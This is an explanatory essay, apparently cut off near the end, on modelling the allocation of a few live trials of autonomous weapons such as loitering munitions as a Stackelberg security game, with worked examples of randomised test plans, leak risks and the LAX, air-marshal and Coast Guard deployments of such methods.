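# Randomised allocation of limited tests for autonomous weapons as a Stackelberg game

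## What the tester decides and how a Stackelberg game models it

Randomised test allocation is a way to choose which tests to run when only a few are possible. The tester assigns a probability to each set of tests the budget allows, then draws one set at random using those probabilities. The idea comes from Stackelberg games in game theory, in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds to it. Randomised allocation addresses a difficulty in testing autonomous weapons, which can meet far more situations than any test budget can reproduce.

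### Autonomous weapons and the shortage of live trials

The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy, a drone that hunts radar emitters, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). A recent example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (an armed drone that searches an area for a target and then flies into it), which can reportedly find and attack targets with no operator in contact.

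The boundary of the category is blurred. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is, since both the technology and how people choose to use it come in degrees. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, yet Just Security reports that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. This matters to a tester because every decision operators hand over adds situations that the software must handle without anyone to correct it.

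Live testing takes two main forms. In live developmental testing, a test team runs the system on a closed range and controls what it encounters, while engineers are still improving it. In operational testing, the system goes into a realistic wargame or training exercise alongside human operators and other equipment. Both kinds of test are scarce. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), simulation can run through trillions of scenarios but relies on simplifying assumptions that reduce accuracy, while the most accurate tests are expensive, slow and can cover few circumstances. A full trial of a loitering munition also uses up the munition.

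But the Department of Defense estimates that weather, terrain, bystanders, friendly units and enemy actions produce "billions to trillions of combinations" of conditions that could matter. A human operator of an ordinary weapon notices unusual conditions and adjusts, whereas an autonomous weapon has to adjust by itself. If it relies on machine learning, there may be no physical model that predicts its output from its input, so a good result in one set of conditions is weak evidence about another.

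### Scenarios, plans and the two players

A scenario is one set of conditions in which the tester could try the weapon, such as GPS jamming with decoy vehicles present. The budget is the number of live trials the tester can run, and a test plan is the set of scenarios the tester will try within that budget.

This approach is useful only if the list of scenarios is short. With a billion scenarios and ten trials, the average scenario has one chance in a hundred million of being tested, and distributing the trials differently would do little to change that. Someone must first group similar conditions and discard the uninformative ones. The Department of Defense already recommends running large batches of cheap simulations first, then concentrating live tests on the most informative conditions. The game covers only the scenarios that remain after this sorting.

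The Stackelberg game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which a leading firm moves first and a rival reacts (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025, *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*). Here the tester is the leader, and the follower responds to the tester's commitment by exploiting whatever the tests do not cover.

The tester, as leader, commits to a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over test plans. The test team then carries out one plan drawn from this distribution, the realised draw. A scenario's coverage probability is the chance that the drawn plan includes it, which equals the sum of the probabilities of all the plans that contain it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that applies directly. Suppose there are three scenarios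 and two trials, and the tester chooses with equal probability between a plan with scenarios 1 and 2 and a plan with scenarios 2 and 3. The coverage probabilities of the three scenarios are then 0.5, 1 and 0.5. They sum to 2, the number of trials, as they always do when each trial tests one scenario, no plan repeats a scenario and every plan uses all the available trials.

A best response is the choice that serves the follower best, given what it knows of the leader's strategy. The leader finds a good commitment by working out the follower's best response to each mixed strategy and then picking the mixed strategy with the least bad consequences. The result is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower takes the choice the leader prefers whenever it is indifferent between several. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that this condition mainly serves to make the optimum well defined, since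 a leader can usually shift the probabilities slightly and turn the follower's indifference into a strict preference.

Published work on this model comes from fields other than weapon testing. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used it to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service has used it to assign marshals to flights. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for evaluating AI models, and *VCAO* (2026) applies it to finding vulnerabilities in operating systems. The nearest military example is the paper by Iqbal and colleagues, but it deals with protecting one side's tanks from the other side's drones, not with allocating tests. No application to a weapon test programme has come to light, so claims about weapons rest on the mathematics and on analogy.

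### Residual loss

Three numbers describe each scenario i. The value v_i is the harm caused if the weapon enters service with a fault in that scenario and the follower exploits it. The detection chance d_i is the probability that a trial of the scenario reveals the fault. The coverage c_i is the probability that the scenario gets a trial.

With probability c_i × d_i the scenario gets a trial and the trial reveals the fault. Engineers then repair it and the harm is zero. In every other case the harm is v_i. The expected harm if the follower goes for scenario i, its residual loss, is therefore

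v_i(1 − d_i c_i).

The follower picks the scenario with the largest residual loss. The tester chooses the c_i, each between 0 and 1 and summing to the number of trials, to minimise that loss.

Treating a tested scenario as "covered" is a strong assumption, because a trial reduces harm only if somebody repairs the fault before fielding, the repair works, and it breaks nothing else. If a programme office reads the test report and fields the weapon unchanged, the residual loss is still v_i, however large c_i was. The formula also assumes that a trial in one scenario reveals nothing about the others. That is too pessimistic when faults share a cause, a connection that designed experiments exploit.

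In an example with invented numbers, the tester can run one trial and has two scenarios to choose from. Jamming with decoys has a value of 10 and a detection chance of 0.8, while heavy rain on open ground has a value of 5 and a detection chance of 0.4.

| Tester's strategy | Residual loss, jamming | Residual loss, rain | Loss after the follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try jamming | 2 | 5 | 5 |
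| Always try rain | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Even chance of each | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Jamming 0.7, rain 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

If c is the probability of the jamming trial, the residual loss is 10 − 8c for jamming and 3 + 2c for rain. Raising c lowers the first and raises the second, and both equal 4.4 at c = 0.7. Moving c in either direction from that point gives the follower an option worth more than 4.4. The gain over the best fixed plan is modest, since that plan's loss is 5. An even lottery has a loss of 6, which is worse than the fixed plan, so randomising helps only if the probabilities are well chosen.

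### Who or what the follower could be

An enemy is the obvious candidate for the follower. It looks for conditions in which the weapon is likely to have an undiscovered fault and creates them, by jamming or by parking decoys along a road. To respond as the model assumes, it would have to know the coverage probabilities and roughly how well each trial detects faults. It might learn the probabilities from a stolen planning document or from years of watching test ranges. It would not need to know how the tester values the scenarios. As Korzhyk and colleagues note of attackers in general, a follower that knows its own payoffs only needs to know the mixed strategy.

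However, the enemy must not learn which test the lottery picked. If it does in the example above, it chooses rain when the lottery has picked jamming, for a loss of 5, and jamming when the lottery has picked rain, for a loss of 10. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the average loss is 6.5, which is worse than the 5 the tester would lose by always testing jamming. An airport can draw a new patrol schedule each day, but a weapon may go through its main trials once and then serve for decades, and the test records would have to stay secret all that time. An enemy that captures a weapon and experiments on it can learn even more, because it sees which faults remain.

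Kim and colleagues defend the assumption of an observant follower as conservative. They study audits of the human feedback used to train language models, where attackers will rarely see the whole auditing strategy but can often learn parts of it. They argue that a policy that holds up under partial leakage should also hold up in milder conditions. The argument is sound for leaks of the probabilities of selecting each test, but it does not cover a leak of the actual selection, which is worse for the tester than anything the basic model allows for.

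A developer is a different sort of follower because it moves before the trials rather than after fielding. A contractor that expects a jamming trial can tune the software for jamming and neglect rain. It would have to know the schedule, or at least the weights, while it could still change the design, and its own engineers may well be helping to prepare the range. The residual-loss formula fits this case badly because it takes the fault as given, whereas the developer's effort decides whether the fault exists at all. A credible chance of a rain trial could prevent the fault even if the trial never took place. The developer's gain also differs from the tester's loss, since it is the money saved on preparation minus whatever a failed test would cost the developer.

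A failure process, finally, does not respond to the tester's choices. Rain, for example, is no more likely to fall because the tester skipped testing in it. The tester may still treat failure as if it came from an opponent when there is no trustworthy estimate of how often each scenario will occur. In the proposal by Kim and colleagues for allocating reviewers of AI models, the adversary can represent this uncertainty about where failures will happen.

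The cautious lottery can do worse than a fixed choice when the tester knows how often each scenario occurs. If service records showed that jamming and rain would occur equally often, the tester in the example should always try jamming, for an average loss of 3.5, compared with 4.4 under the lottery. With known frequencies the tester never needs a lottery, because it can rank scenarios by frequency times value times detection chance and try those at the top. Randomising against a failure process is therefore justified only to the extent that those frequencies are unknown.

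### When commitment helps

A player can profit from letting an opponent see its strategy, as a small game in Korzhyk and colleagues shows. The leader chooses top or bottom, and the follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both move at once, the leader plays top, which gives it one point more than bottom whatever the follower does. The follower, expecting top, plays left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader instead commits publicly to bottom, the follower plays right and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to play each row with probability one half. The follower then expects 0.5 from either column, breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing right, and the leader averages 2.5. Commitment helps here because it changes what the follower does.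 It can never leave the leader worse off than simultaneous play, since the leader can commit to the strategy it would have used there.

This advantage disappears in the residual-loss model. The game is zero-sum because the follower's gain is exactly the tester's loss, so the follower's best response to any strategy is the one that hurts the tester most. The tester's best commitment is therefore the strategy with the smallest worst-case loss, which is the minimax strategy.

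Simultaneous play gives the same answer, a standard result for finite two-player zero-sum games. In the example, suppose the follower never sees the tester's weights and chooses jamming with probability 0.2 and rain with probability 0.8. If the tester tests jamming, the expected loss is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.4. If it tests rain, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4. No strategy gets the tester below 4.4 against this follower, and the 0.7 lottery guarantees that the expected loss never exceeds 4.4 against any follower. The tester could therefore publish the weights without increasing its expected loss. Iqbal and colleagues warn that Stackelberg models assume the follower observes the commitment perfectly, and that noisy observation can erase the difference between leading and moving simultaneously. In a zero-sum test game, both already give the tester the same expected loss.

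One side's gain seldom equals the other's loss in practice, and Korzhyk and colleagues say that the deployed security games are not zero-sum. In one of their examples, a defender with a single patrol guards three targets that appeal equally to the attacker, but catching the attacker there is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the defender. To minimise the attacker's best payoff, the defender should cover each target with probability 1/3, whereas to maximise its own guaranteed payoff it should use probabilities of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The tester therefore has to decide whether to minimise the opponent's best payoff or maximise its own guaranteed payoff.

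They also prove that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a good reply in simultaneous play if any resource that can cover a group of targets can cover any part of that group. The defender then need not know whether the attacker is watching. Trials that each cover one scenario meet this condition. But the proof assumes that the attacker strikes a single target, and the guarantee often fails when the attacker can strike several. This limits its use for testing, because a developer that cuts corners can neglect many scenarios at once.

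## A worked case: two live trials, five scenarios

Suppose a programme office is about to field a loitering munition and can pay for two live trials. Its engineers have narrowed their concerns to five scenarios and given each a value. GPS jamming with decoy vehicles present has a value of 10, a target driving among civilian traffic 8, loss of the data link during the final approach 6, smoke over the target 4, and low cloud over open ground 2. The example and its numbers are invented.

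We first assume that a trial detects any fault in the scenario it tests. As in the two-scenario example, engineers repair every fault they find, and a trial in one scenario gives no information about the others.

If the two trials always test the most dangerous scenarios, jamming and traffic, the follower chooses the lost link and the loss is 6. No other fixed plan does better, because two trials cannot cover all three scenarios with losses of 6 or more. Choosing two scenarios uniformly at random does not help either. Each scenario then has a 0.4 probability of being tested, so the follower chooses jamming and the expected loss is 10 × 0.6 = 6.

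### The equalising rule

To find a better lottery, start from the loss and work backwards. Let z be the largest expected loss the tester will accept, whatever the follower does. A scenario worth less than z needs no trial at all. A scenario worth more than z needs enough coverage to bring v_i(1 − c_i) down to z. The least coverage that will do is therefore

c_i = max(0, 1 − z/v_i).

A smaller z demands more coverage, and with two trials the coverage probabilities can add up to no more than 2. At z = 4 they add up to 1.43, so the tester can aim lower. At z = 3 they add up to 2.075, slightly more than the budget allows. Between those two values every scenario except low cloud needs some coverage, and the budget condition is

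4 − z(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 2,

which gives z = 3.12. The table sets out the result, along with a second case in which a trial finds the fault only 80% of the time.

| Scenario | Value | Coverage, perfect detection | Residual loss | Coverage, detection 0.8 | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming with decoys | 10 | 0.688 | 3.12 | 0.782 | 3.74 |
| Civilian traffic | 8 | 0.610 | 3.12 | 0.666 | 3.74 |
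| Lost data link | 6 | 0.481 | 3.12 | 0.471 | 3.74 |
| Smoke | 4 | 0.221 | 3.12 | 0.081 | 3.74 |
| Low cloud | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The lottery roughly halves the loss of the best fixed plan. At the optimum, the residual losses of the four covered scenarios must be equal. If they differed, the tester could improve the worst case by moving a little coverage from the scenario with the lowest loss to those with the highest. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, call the targets that tie for the attacker's best payoff the attack set. The defender always has an optimal strategy that covers nothing outside this set, which is why low cloud gets no trial.

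No better lottery exists. To see why, suppose the follower chooses jamming with probability 0.156, traffic with 0.195, the lost link with 0.260 and smoke with 0.390. Each probability times its scenario's value is 1.56. Two trials can remove at most two of these four contributions, so at least 2 × 1.56 = 3.12 remains whichever plan the tester picks, even if the tester knows these probabilities.

The weapon tester's coverage rises with value because the tester loses the value of whatever it misses. This may surprise readers who know search theory, where coverage can fall as value rises. In the simplest game that Hohzaki (2016) describes in *Search Games*, a target hides in one of several cells and a searcher looks in one of them, winning that cell's reward if the target is there. The searcher's best probabilities are proportional to one over the reward. With rewards of 10 and 5, it looks in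 the cell worth 5 two times out of three, because a target trying to minimise the searcher's winnings tends to hide there. A formula from search theory can therefore reverse the tester's priorities if its payoff counts finds instead of misses.

The values are judgements, and errors in them affect the lottery. If smoke is worth 8 and the tester has put it at 4, its coverage of 0.221 leaves an expected loss of 6.23. If low cloud is worth 5, the loss is 5, since it has no coverage. In both cases the lottery still does better than always testing jamming and traffic, which would leave losses of 8 and 6 respectively. But both of the lottery's losses exceed the calculated 3.12, and the tester could not detect this from the calculation.

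### When a trial can miss the fault

If a trial finds the fault with probability d, each scenario needs coverage of (1 − z/v_i)/d, or zero if that is negative, provided no scenario needs more than 1. With d = 0.8, the budget condition becomes 4 − 0.642z = 1.6, and z rises to 3.74. The best fixed plan still leaves 6 because it never tests the lost link. Choosing scenarios uniformly at random now leaves 6.8, which is worse than the fixed plan.

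Weaker detection concentrates the trials on higher-value scenarios. Jamming's coverage rises from 0.688 to 0.782, while smoke's falls from 0.221 to 0.081. Each trial removes less harm, so the loss the tester must accept rises, and scenarios of modest value no longer attract the follower. Once d falls below about 0.72, z exceeds 4 and smoke drops out of the lottery.

Bahamondes and Dahan (2023) analyse a closely related problem in *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection*. A police force can inspect a limited number of warehouses, and smugglers can divide their goods among several. Each inspection finds hidden goods with a probability specific to the warehouse, so the chance that it misses them is one minus the detection rate, as in the tester's problem. The smuggled items all have the same value, whereas the tester's scenarios differ in value.

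A tester also has to know d, which is hard to establish for a weapon that has barely been tested on a range. If the tester assumes perfect detection but d is actually 0.8, it uses the first set of coverage probabilities when it should use the second. The follower then chooses jamming, and the expected loss is 4.49 instead of 3.74.

### Turning coverage into test plans

Because a trial can't be partly run, the test team needs a lottery over pairs of scenarios in which jamming is included 68.8% of the time, traffic 61.0% of the time, and so on. Bahamondes and Dahan solve their game in the same two steps. They first find the inspection probability for each location, then build a schedule that matches those probabilities.

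Systematic sampling does the second step with one random number. It lays the four coverage probabilities end to end on a line of length 2, with jamming from 0 to 0.688, traffic from 0.688 to 1.299, the lost link from 1.299 to 1.779, and smoke from 1.779 to 2. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and selects the two scenarios that contain the points u and u + 1. If u is 0.5, the points are 0.5 and 1.5, and the plan is to test jamming and the lost link. Each scenario's chance of selection equals the length of its stretch, and no scenario can be selected twice because no stretch is longer than 1. Researchers on security games call the method comb sampling, after the evenly spaced points, and credit it to Tsai, Yin and colleagues (2010), in *Urban Security*.

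The method gives four possible plans.

| Test plan | Range of u | Probability | Most valuable scenario left out | Loss if the follower knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and traffic | 0 to 0.299 | 0.299 | Lost link | 6 |
| Jamming and lost link | 0.299 to 0.688 | 0.390 | Traffic | 8 |
| Traffic and lost link | 0.688 to 0.779 | 0.091 | Jamming | 10 |
| Traffic and smoke | 0.779 to 1 | 0.221 | Jamming | 10 |

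The plans have probabilities 23/77, 30/77, 7/77 and 17/77. Jamming appears in the top two rows, so its coverage is 53/77, or 0.688. Coverage is (23 + 7 + 17)/77 = 47/77, or 0.610, for traffic and (30 + 7)/77 = 37/77, or 0.481, for the lost link. Smoke appears only in the last row, so its coverage is 17/77, or 0.221. These match the coverage probabilities the rule called for.

This works only if the range can stage every pair of scenarios together. Otherwise, there might be no lottery that produces the right coverage. *Practical Scalability for Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Schlenker and colleagues, 2018) discusses this problem for air marshals who must fly round trips.

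### What a leak costs

The last column of the table gives the loss when the follower learns which pair of scenarios was drawn. Weighted by the probabilities, it averages 8.03, more than two and a half times the loss when the draw is secret. It is also worse than the loss of 6 under the fixed plan, which has no draw to leak. No lottery can bring the average below 6 if the follower sees the draw, because every pair leaves out at least one scenario worth 6 or more.

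Suppose the follower learns the draw with some probability and otherwise knows only the weights. On these figures, the lottery has the lower expected loss as long as that probability is below 59%. The threshold is specific to this example, but it suggests that randomising can still be worthwhile when there is a fair amount of doubt about security. However, the draw has to stay secret for the weapon's whole service life.

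If an enemy learns only part of the draw, the way the tester builds the lottery matters. In *Security Games with Information Leakage*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015) work through a case with four targets and two guards, in which the defender breaks even when nothing leaks. They let the attacker see whether target 1 has a guard. If the defender always guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, it loses 4/3 on average. If it produces the same coverage by using all six possible pairs, it loses 8/9. Its best strategy is to guard target 1 every time, so the attacker learns nothing from seeing the guard there, and the loss falls to 1/3.

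The same happens with the munition. Under the four-plan lottery, a follower that learns whether the jamming trial took place can raise the expected loss from 3.12 to 6.23. If the trial did not take place, the follower uses jamming. If it did, the second trial went to traffic or to the lost link, and traffic becomes the better target. Learning whether the traffic trial took place, or whether the lost-link trial did, raises the loss by the same amount. Since 6.23 is more than 6, one leaked fact can cancel the benefit of randomising with these plans.

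Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, trace the problem to methods such as comb sampling, which use few plans to keep the computation small. They prove that when the defender uses all its resources, anyone who observes a target with coverage strictly between 0 and 1 always learns something about the rest. They propose keeping the coverage probabilities and choosing the lottery with the greatest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. For the munition, that lottery uses all six pairs of the top four scenarios, with probabilities ranging from 0.350 for jamming with traffic to 0.051 for the lost link with smoke. A leak about any one scenario then leaves an expected loss of at most 5.82, slightly better than the fixed plan. A leak of the whole draw still leaves 7.92, so spreading the lottery protects against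 little more than partial leaks.

A tester who knows which trial outsiders will notice can do better. Jamming is a plausible candidate because it disrupts receivers well outside the range. If the tester runs that trial every time, outsiders learn nothing from noticing it. The equalising rule then divides the second trial among the remaining scenarios, with probability 0.538 for traffic, 0.385 for the lost link and 0.077 for smoke. The expected loss is 3.69, only 0.57 above the figure for perfect secrecy. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues warn against tailoring a strategy to a guess about leaks, because an attacker can plant false signs of what it is watching and draw resources away from its real target. Always testing jamming is less vulnerable to this trick than most such adjustments, since jamming is also the most valuable scenario.

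### The guarantee before and after the draw

An official asked to approve the munition might object even if the draw stayed secret. The figure of 3.12 is an average over all possible draws, but the munition enters service after one particular draw. In 24 draws out of 77, the jamming trial does not take place. The official must then approve a weapon that nobody has tested under jamming, knowing that jamming is the worst of the five scenarios, and a good average over all the draws would be little reassurance.

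The objection describes the mathematics correctly. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, define the worst case of a random choice as the lowest expected value that an opponent can force by moving before the draw. In their smallest example, the opponent decides which of two options is worth 1 and which is worth 0. Any fixed choice guarantees only 0, but tossing a fair coin guarantees an expected value of 1/2. That value is an average, because after the toss the player holds a single option worth either 1 or 0. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) extends the approach to choosing experimental sites at random, and it also measures a random choice by its average risk.

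The usual reply is that the result of the draw matters only if the follower knows it. An enemy that does not know whether the jamming trial took place cannot aim for the gap, so the official's private knowledge adds no danger. The example partly supports this. The follower described earlier chooses among the four scenarios with probabilities 0.156, 0.195, 0.260 and 0.390. Against that follower, each of the four plans leaves exactly 3.12, even after the draw, so an official who expected it would have no reason to prefer one result to another.

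But the follower does not have to mix in those proportions. Under the lottery it expects 3.12 from any of the four scenarios, so it can choose jamming every time and do just as well. The average loss is still 3.12, but a programme with one munition and one draw loses 10 if the draw omitted jamming and 0 if it did not. The reply therefore supports the lottery as a policy, but the official could still get a bad result. Someone who cares more about avoiding a loss of 10 than about the average can reasonably prefer the fixed plan.

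The objection would be weaker if there were many draws, because averages would then mean more. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) recommends random choice for a decision maker who will take several actions and wants a good total, because the set as a whole hedges against any one action turning out badly. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, show how a shop could do without the lottery. If the best mix uses three price lists with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a chain with 50 sales regions can apply them in 10, 15 and 25 regions respectively.

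A weapon tester cannot copy the shop's approach because all copies of the munition share a design. A jamming trial on one copy finds the fault for the whole fleet, so dividing the plans among batches would only mean paying for more trials. A defence ministry with many weapon programmes could let each hold its own secret draw and judge the results together. That would make the average achievable, provided the programmes carried similar stakes, but the ministry would also have to accept in advance that some weapons will go into service with their worst scenario untried. Whether any ministry would accept this is an institutional question outside the model's scope.

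The official may also be tempted to reject an alarming draw and ask for another. If the office rejects every plan without jamming, it runs jamming and traffic 43% of the time and jamming and the lost link 57% of the time. A follower that expects this chooses traffic, and the expected loss rises to 4.53. An office that will not field the munition without a jamming trial should say so before the draw and rebuild the lottery around that requirement. That gives the strategy that always runs the jamming trial, with an expected loss of 3.69.

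| Strategy | Expected loss, draw secret | Expected loss, draw leaked | Largest loss after any one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always jamming and traffic | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Four-plan lottery | 3.12 | 8.03 | 10 |
| Always jamming, lottery for the second trial | 3.69 | 6.92 | 8 |

The compromise in the last row weakens the guarantee only slightly and removes the draws that officials would find hardest to defend. It also has the lowest expected loss of the three if the chance of a complete leak is between 34% and 71%. Below that range the four-plan lottery is best, and above it the fixed plan is.

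The office can also act on what it knows after the draw, for example by forbidding operators to use the munition under jamming until a later trial. This removes the harm in that scenario but makes the weapon less useful. It also reveals the draw if the enemy learns of the order or notices that the munition never flies when jammers are on. The enemy can then ground the munition by jamming.

### Many cheap runs

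Randomising helps with two live trials because a fixed plan must either test a scenario or leave it untested. Adding trials does not necessarily solve this. With a third live trial and perfect detection, the best fixed plan leaves 4 and the best lottery leaves 1.75, a larger proportional advantage for the lottery than with two trials. The advantage shrinks when the tester has many runs that each provide a small part of the testing.

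Suppose the tester replaces the live trials with 20 cheap simulation runs, and each run finds the fault in its scenario with probability 0.3, independently of the others. After n runs in scenario i, the residual loss is v_i × 0.7ⁿ. If runs were divisible, the tester would again equalise the losses, this time without a lottery. It would assign 5.83 runs to jamming, 5.20 to traffic, 4.40 to the lost link, 3.26 to smoke and 1.32 to low cloud, leaving a residual loss of 1.25 in every scenario. The best fixed plan in whole runs is 6, 5, 5, 3 and 1, which leaves a loss of 1.40 in low cloud and less elsewhere. Reducing the loss below 1.40 in every scenario would take 21 runs.

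A lottery over whole-number plans can lower the worst expected loss to about 1.27. That is roughly a tenth below the fixed plan's loss, compared with a reduction of almost half with two live trials. Choosing the numbers well matters far more than randomising them, since an even split of four runs per scenario leaves a worst expected loss of 2.40. A leak also matters less than it does with two live trials. The least favourable plan in the lottery gives jamming five runs where six would be better, and a follower that knew this could cause an expected loss of 1.68.

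With divisible effort, randomising cannot help, because each further run on a scenario achieves less than the one before. Six jamming runs leave 1.18. An even chance of five or seven runs uses the same number on average but leaves 1.25, because adding a seventh run gains less than dropping the sixth loses. *Hide-and-Search Game with the Risk Criterion* (Iida, Hohzaki and Sato, 1994) treats search effort as divisible, with diminishing returns in detection, and the searcher's single best strategy involves no chance. Guan and Mišić find the same divide in pricing. Randomising gains nothing if the seller can choose any price between two others and revenue has a suitable curved shape, but it can help when the seller must pick from a list. In tests based on grocery sales data, it raised worst-case revenue by as much as 92%. Hohzaki's survey also covers a 1981 model by Subelman that is closer to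 the tester's 20 runs, in which the searcher divides a limited number of looks among the cells.

The weakest part of this comparison is the assumption that simulation runs are independent, because they all use the same simulator. If the simulator leaves out the physical effect that causes the jamming fault, no run can find that fault, and the residual loss stays at 10 however many runs the tester does. Only a live trial can find such a fault, so a tester with a large simulation budget may still have to decide how to allocate two live trials.

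## Airport checkpoints and air marshals: solving large allocation games

A tester with five scenarios and two trials can work out the best lottery by hand. Security agencies needed the same kind of lottery to assign hundreds of air marshals to thousands of flights. The algorithms researchers built for them could also handle a much longer list of weapon scenarios, and the agencies' experience gives some idea of how randomised allocation works in practice.

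### Three deployments

Los Angeles International Airport has eight terminals and several inbound roads, and its police have too few officers and dogs to watch them all. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes ARMOR, a program that since August 2007 has randomly chosen which roads get a vehicle checkpoint and which terminals the bomb-sniffing dogs patrol. The police previously rotated checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes. They never used the same checkpoint two days running, so an observer could rule out one road every day.

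An officer enters the number of checkpoints or dog teams available, and ARMOR computes the probabilities and draws a schedule. The officer can force or forbid a particular checkpoint, much as the munition's tester might insist on a jamming trial. The officer can also ask for another draw, but users rarely do. Rejecting unwelcome draws would weaken the guarantee, as it did for the munition's tester.

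The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting a second program, IRIS, in October 2009 to randomise which international flights carry marshals. Each marshal flies a tour that ends in the home city, so IRIS chooses among tours instead of single flights. It also needs four numbers to value each flight, which would have meant entering 10,284 numbers by hand for one week's 2,571 flights. The developers instead had officials score general attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers however many flights there were. A weapon tester with hundreds of scenarios could similarly score conditions such as jamming or nearby civilians and combine the scores.

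The US Coast Guard has used a third program, PROTECT, to randomise boat patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. An and Tambe report in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* that its use later spread to New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

### What the evaluations found

Terrorist attacks on airports are so rare that nobody can count the ones a schedule prevented. Jain and colleagues considered switching between old and new schedules for six months to a year and comparing the results, but decided against it because traffic, politics and the number of adversaries would not stay constant. Attackers who saw the schedules alternate might also behave differently from attackers who saw only one kind.

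The arrest records are weak evidence that ARMOR works. Checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the 15 months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, nearly ten times the monthly rate. But the number of checkpoints also changed, as Jain and colleagues point out, and more checkpoints would find more drugs wherever the police put them. A driver carrying drugs is also unlike the follower in the model, who studies the schedule before acting.

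Jain and colleagues regard continued use by the two agencies as perhaps the strongest evidence. It shows that officers found the schedules workable and were glad to stop writing them by hand. It does not show whether the schedules made an attack less likely to succeed. The air marshals evaluated IRIS themselves and concluded that it met their requirements, but they did not disclose the details. An and Tambe mention a comparison of PROTECT with schedules made by people and an exercise with mock attackers, but give no results for either.

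In simulations using the airport's actual game models for dog patrols, Jain and colleagues compared optimised random schedules with schedules that treated all terminals alike. The defender's average payoff was −1.47 with six dog teams placed uniformly at random, and 1.11 with only three teams on the optimised schedule. In the air marshal simulations, which used real flights but invented payoffs, uniform randomisation achieved 81% of the optimised result across the largest region.

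The optimised lottery was bound to do at least as well as the alternatives in these comparisons, because the simulated attacker behaved exactly as the optimisation assumed. But the size of the gap shows that, if the model is roughly right, choosing the probabilities well can help as much as doubling the number of dogs.

### The $100 million saving

Kim and colleagues state that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million, citing two benefit-cost studies. One is Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020). The other, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), tries out a method on ten research products for the Coast Guard.

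In a later review, CREATE (2023), a centre at the University of Southern California that studies the economics of terrorism, put the cost of IRIS at $1.75 million and its median net benefit at $529.8 million. For PROTECT, the figures were $0.71 million and $35.5 million. If the IRIS estimate is sound, that program alone would justify the claim.

These figures are model estimates, and "saved" makes them sound firmer than they are. Farrow and von Winterfeldt warn that estimates of security benefits are very uncertain, and they had so little data that they used a simple linear model of costs and risk reduction. The evaluators also had ties to the research. CREATE, where von Winterfeldt is based, channelled federal funding to the work behind ARMOR and IRIS. Milind Tambe, who helped develop both programs, co-wrote the paper containing the $100 million claim.

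IRIS would have covered its cost even if its benefits were 300 times smaller than estimated. It is reasonable to believe the software paid for itself, but the $100 million should not count as a measured saving. That figure is also of little use for judging weapon tests, where the harm from a missed fault and the chance of repairing one are both different.

### One linear program per response

The basic method for finding a Stackelberg strategy, which Jain and colleagues credit to Conitzer and Sandholm (2006), goes through the follower's possible responses one at a time. For each response, it finds the leader's best mixed strategy among those that would make the follower choose that response. This step is a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The leader then uses whichever of these strategies gives it the highest payoff.

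The small game used earlier to show the value of commitment needs two such programs. If the leader plays top with probability p, the follower expects p from left and 1 − p from right. The follower is willing to choose left only if p is at least 0.5, and the leader then gets p, which is at most 1. The follower is willing to choose right only if p is at most 0.5, and the leader then gets 2 + p, which is at most 2.5. The second program gives the leader a higher payoff, so the leader commits to p = 0.5.

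This is quick when the leader has two options. But each program needs a variable for every test plan, and the number of plans grows very quickly. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues calculate that a defender with 10 patrols and 100 targets has about 17 trillion possible assignments. A tester with 40 scenarios and 6 trials would have 3.8 million plans, which is manageable, but one with 100 scenarios and 10 trials would also have about 17 trillion.

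### Coverage probabilities in place of plans

ERASER, one of the algorithms that Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses one coverage probability per target instead of one probability per plan. With 100 targets, it needs 100 probabilities instead of 17 trillion. This works because, in these games, the outcome of an attack depends only on which target the attacker strikes and whether that target is covered.

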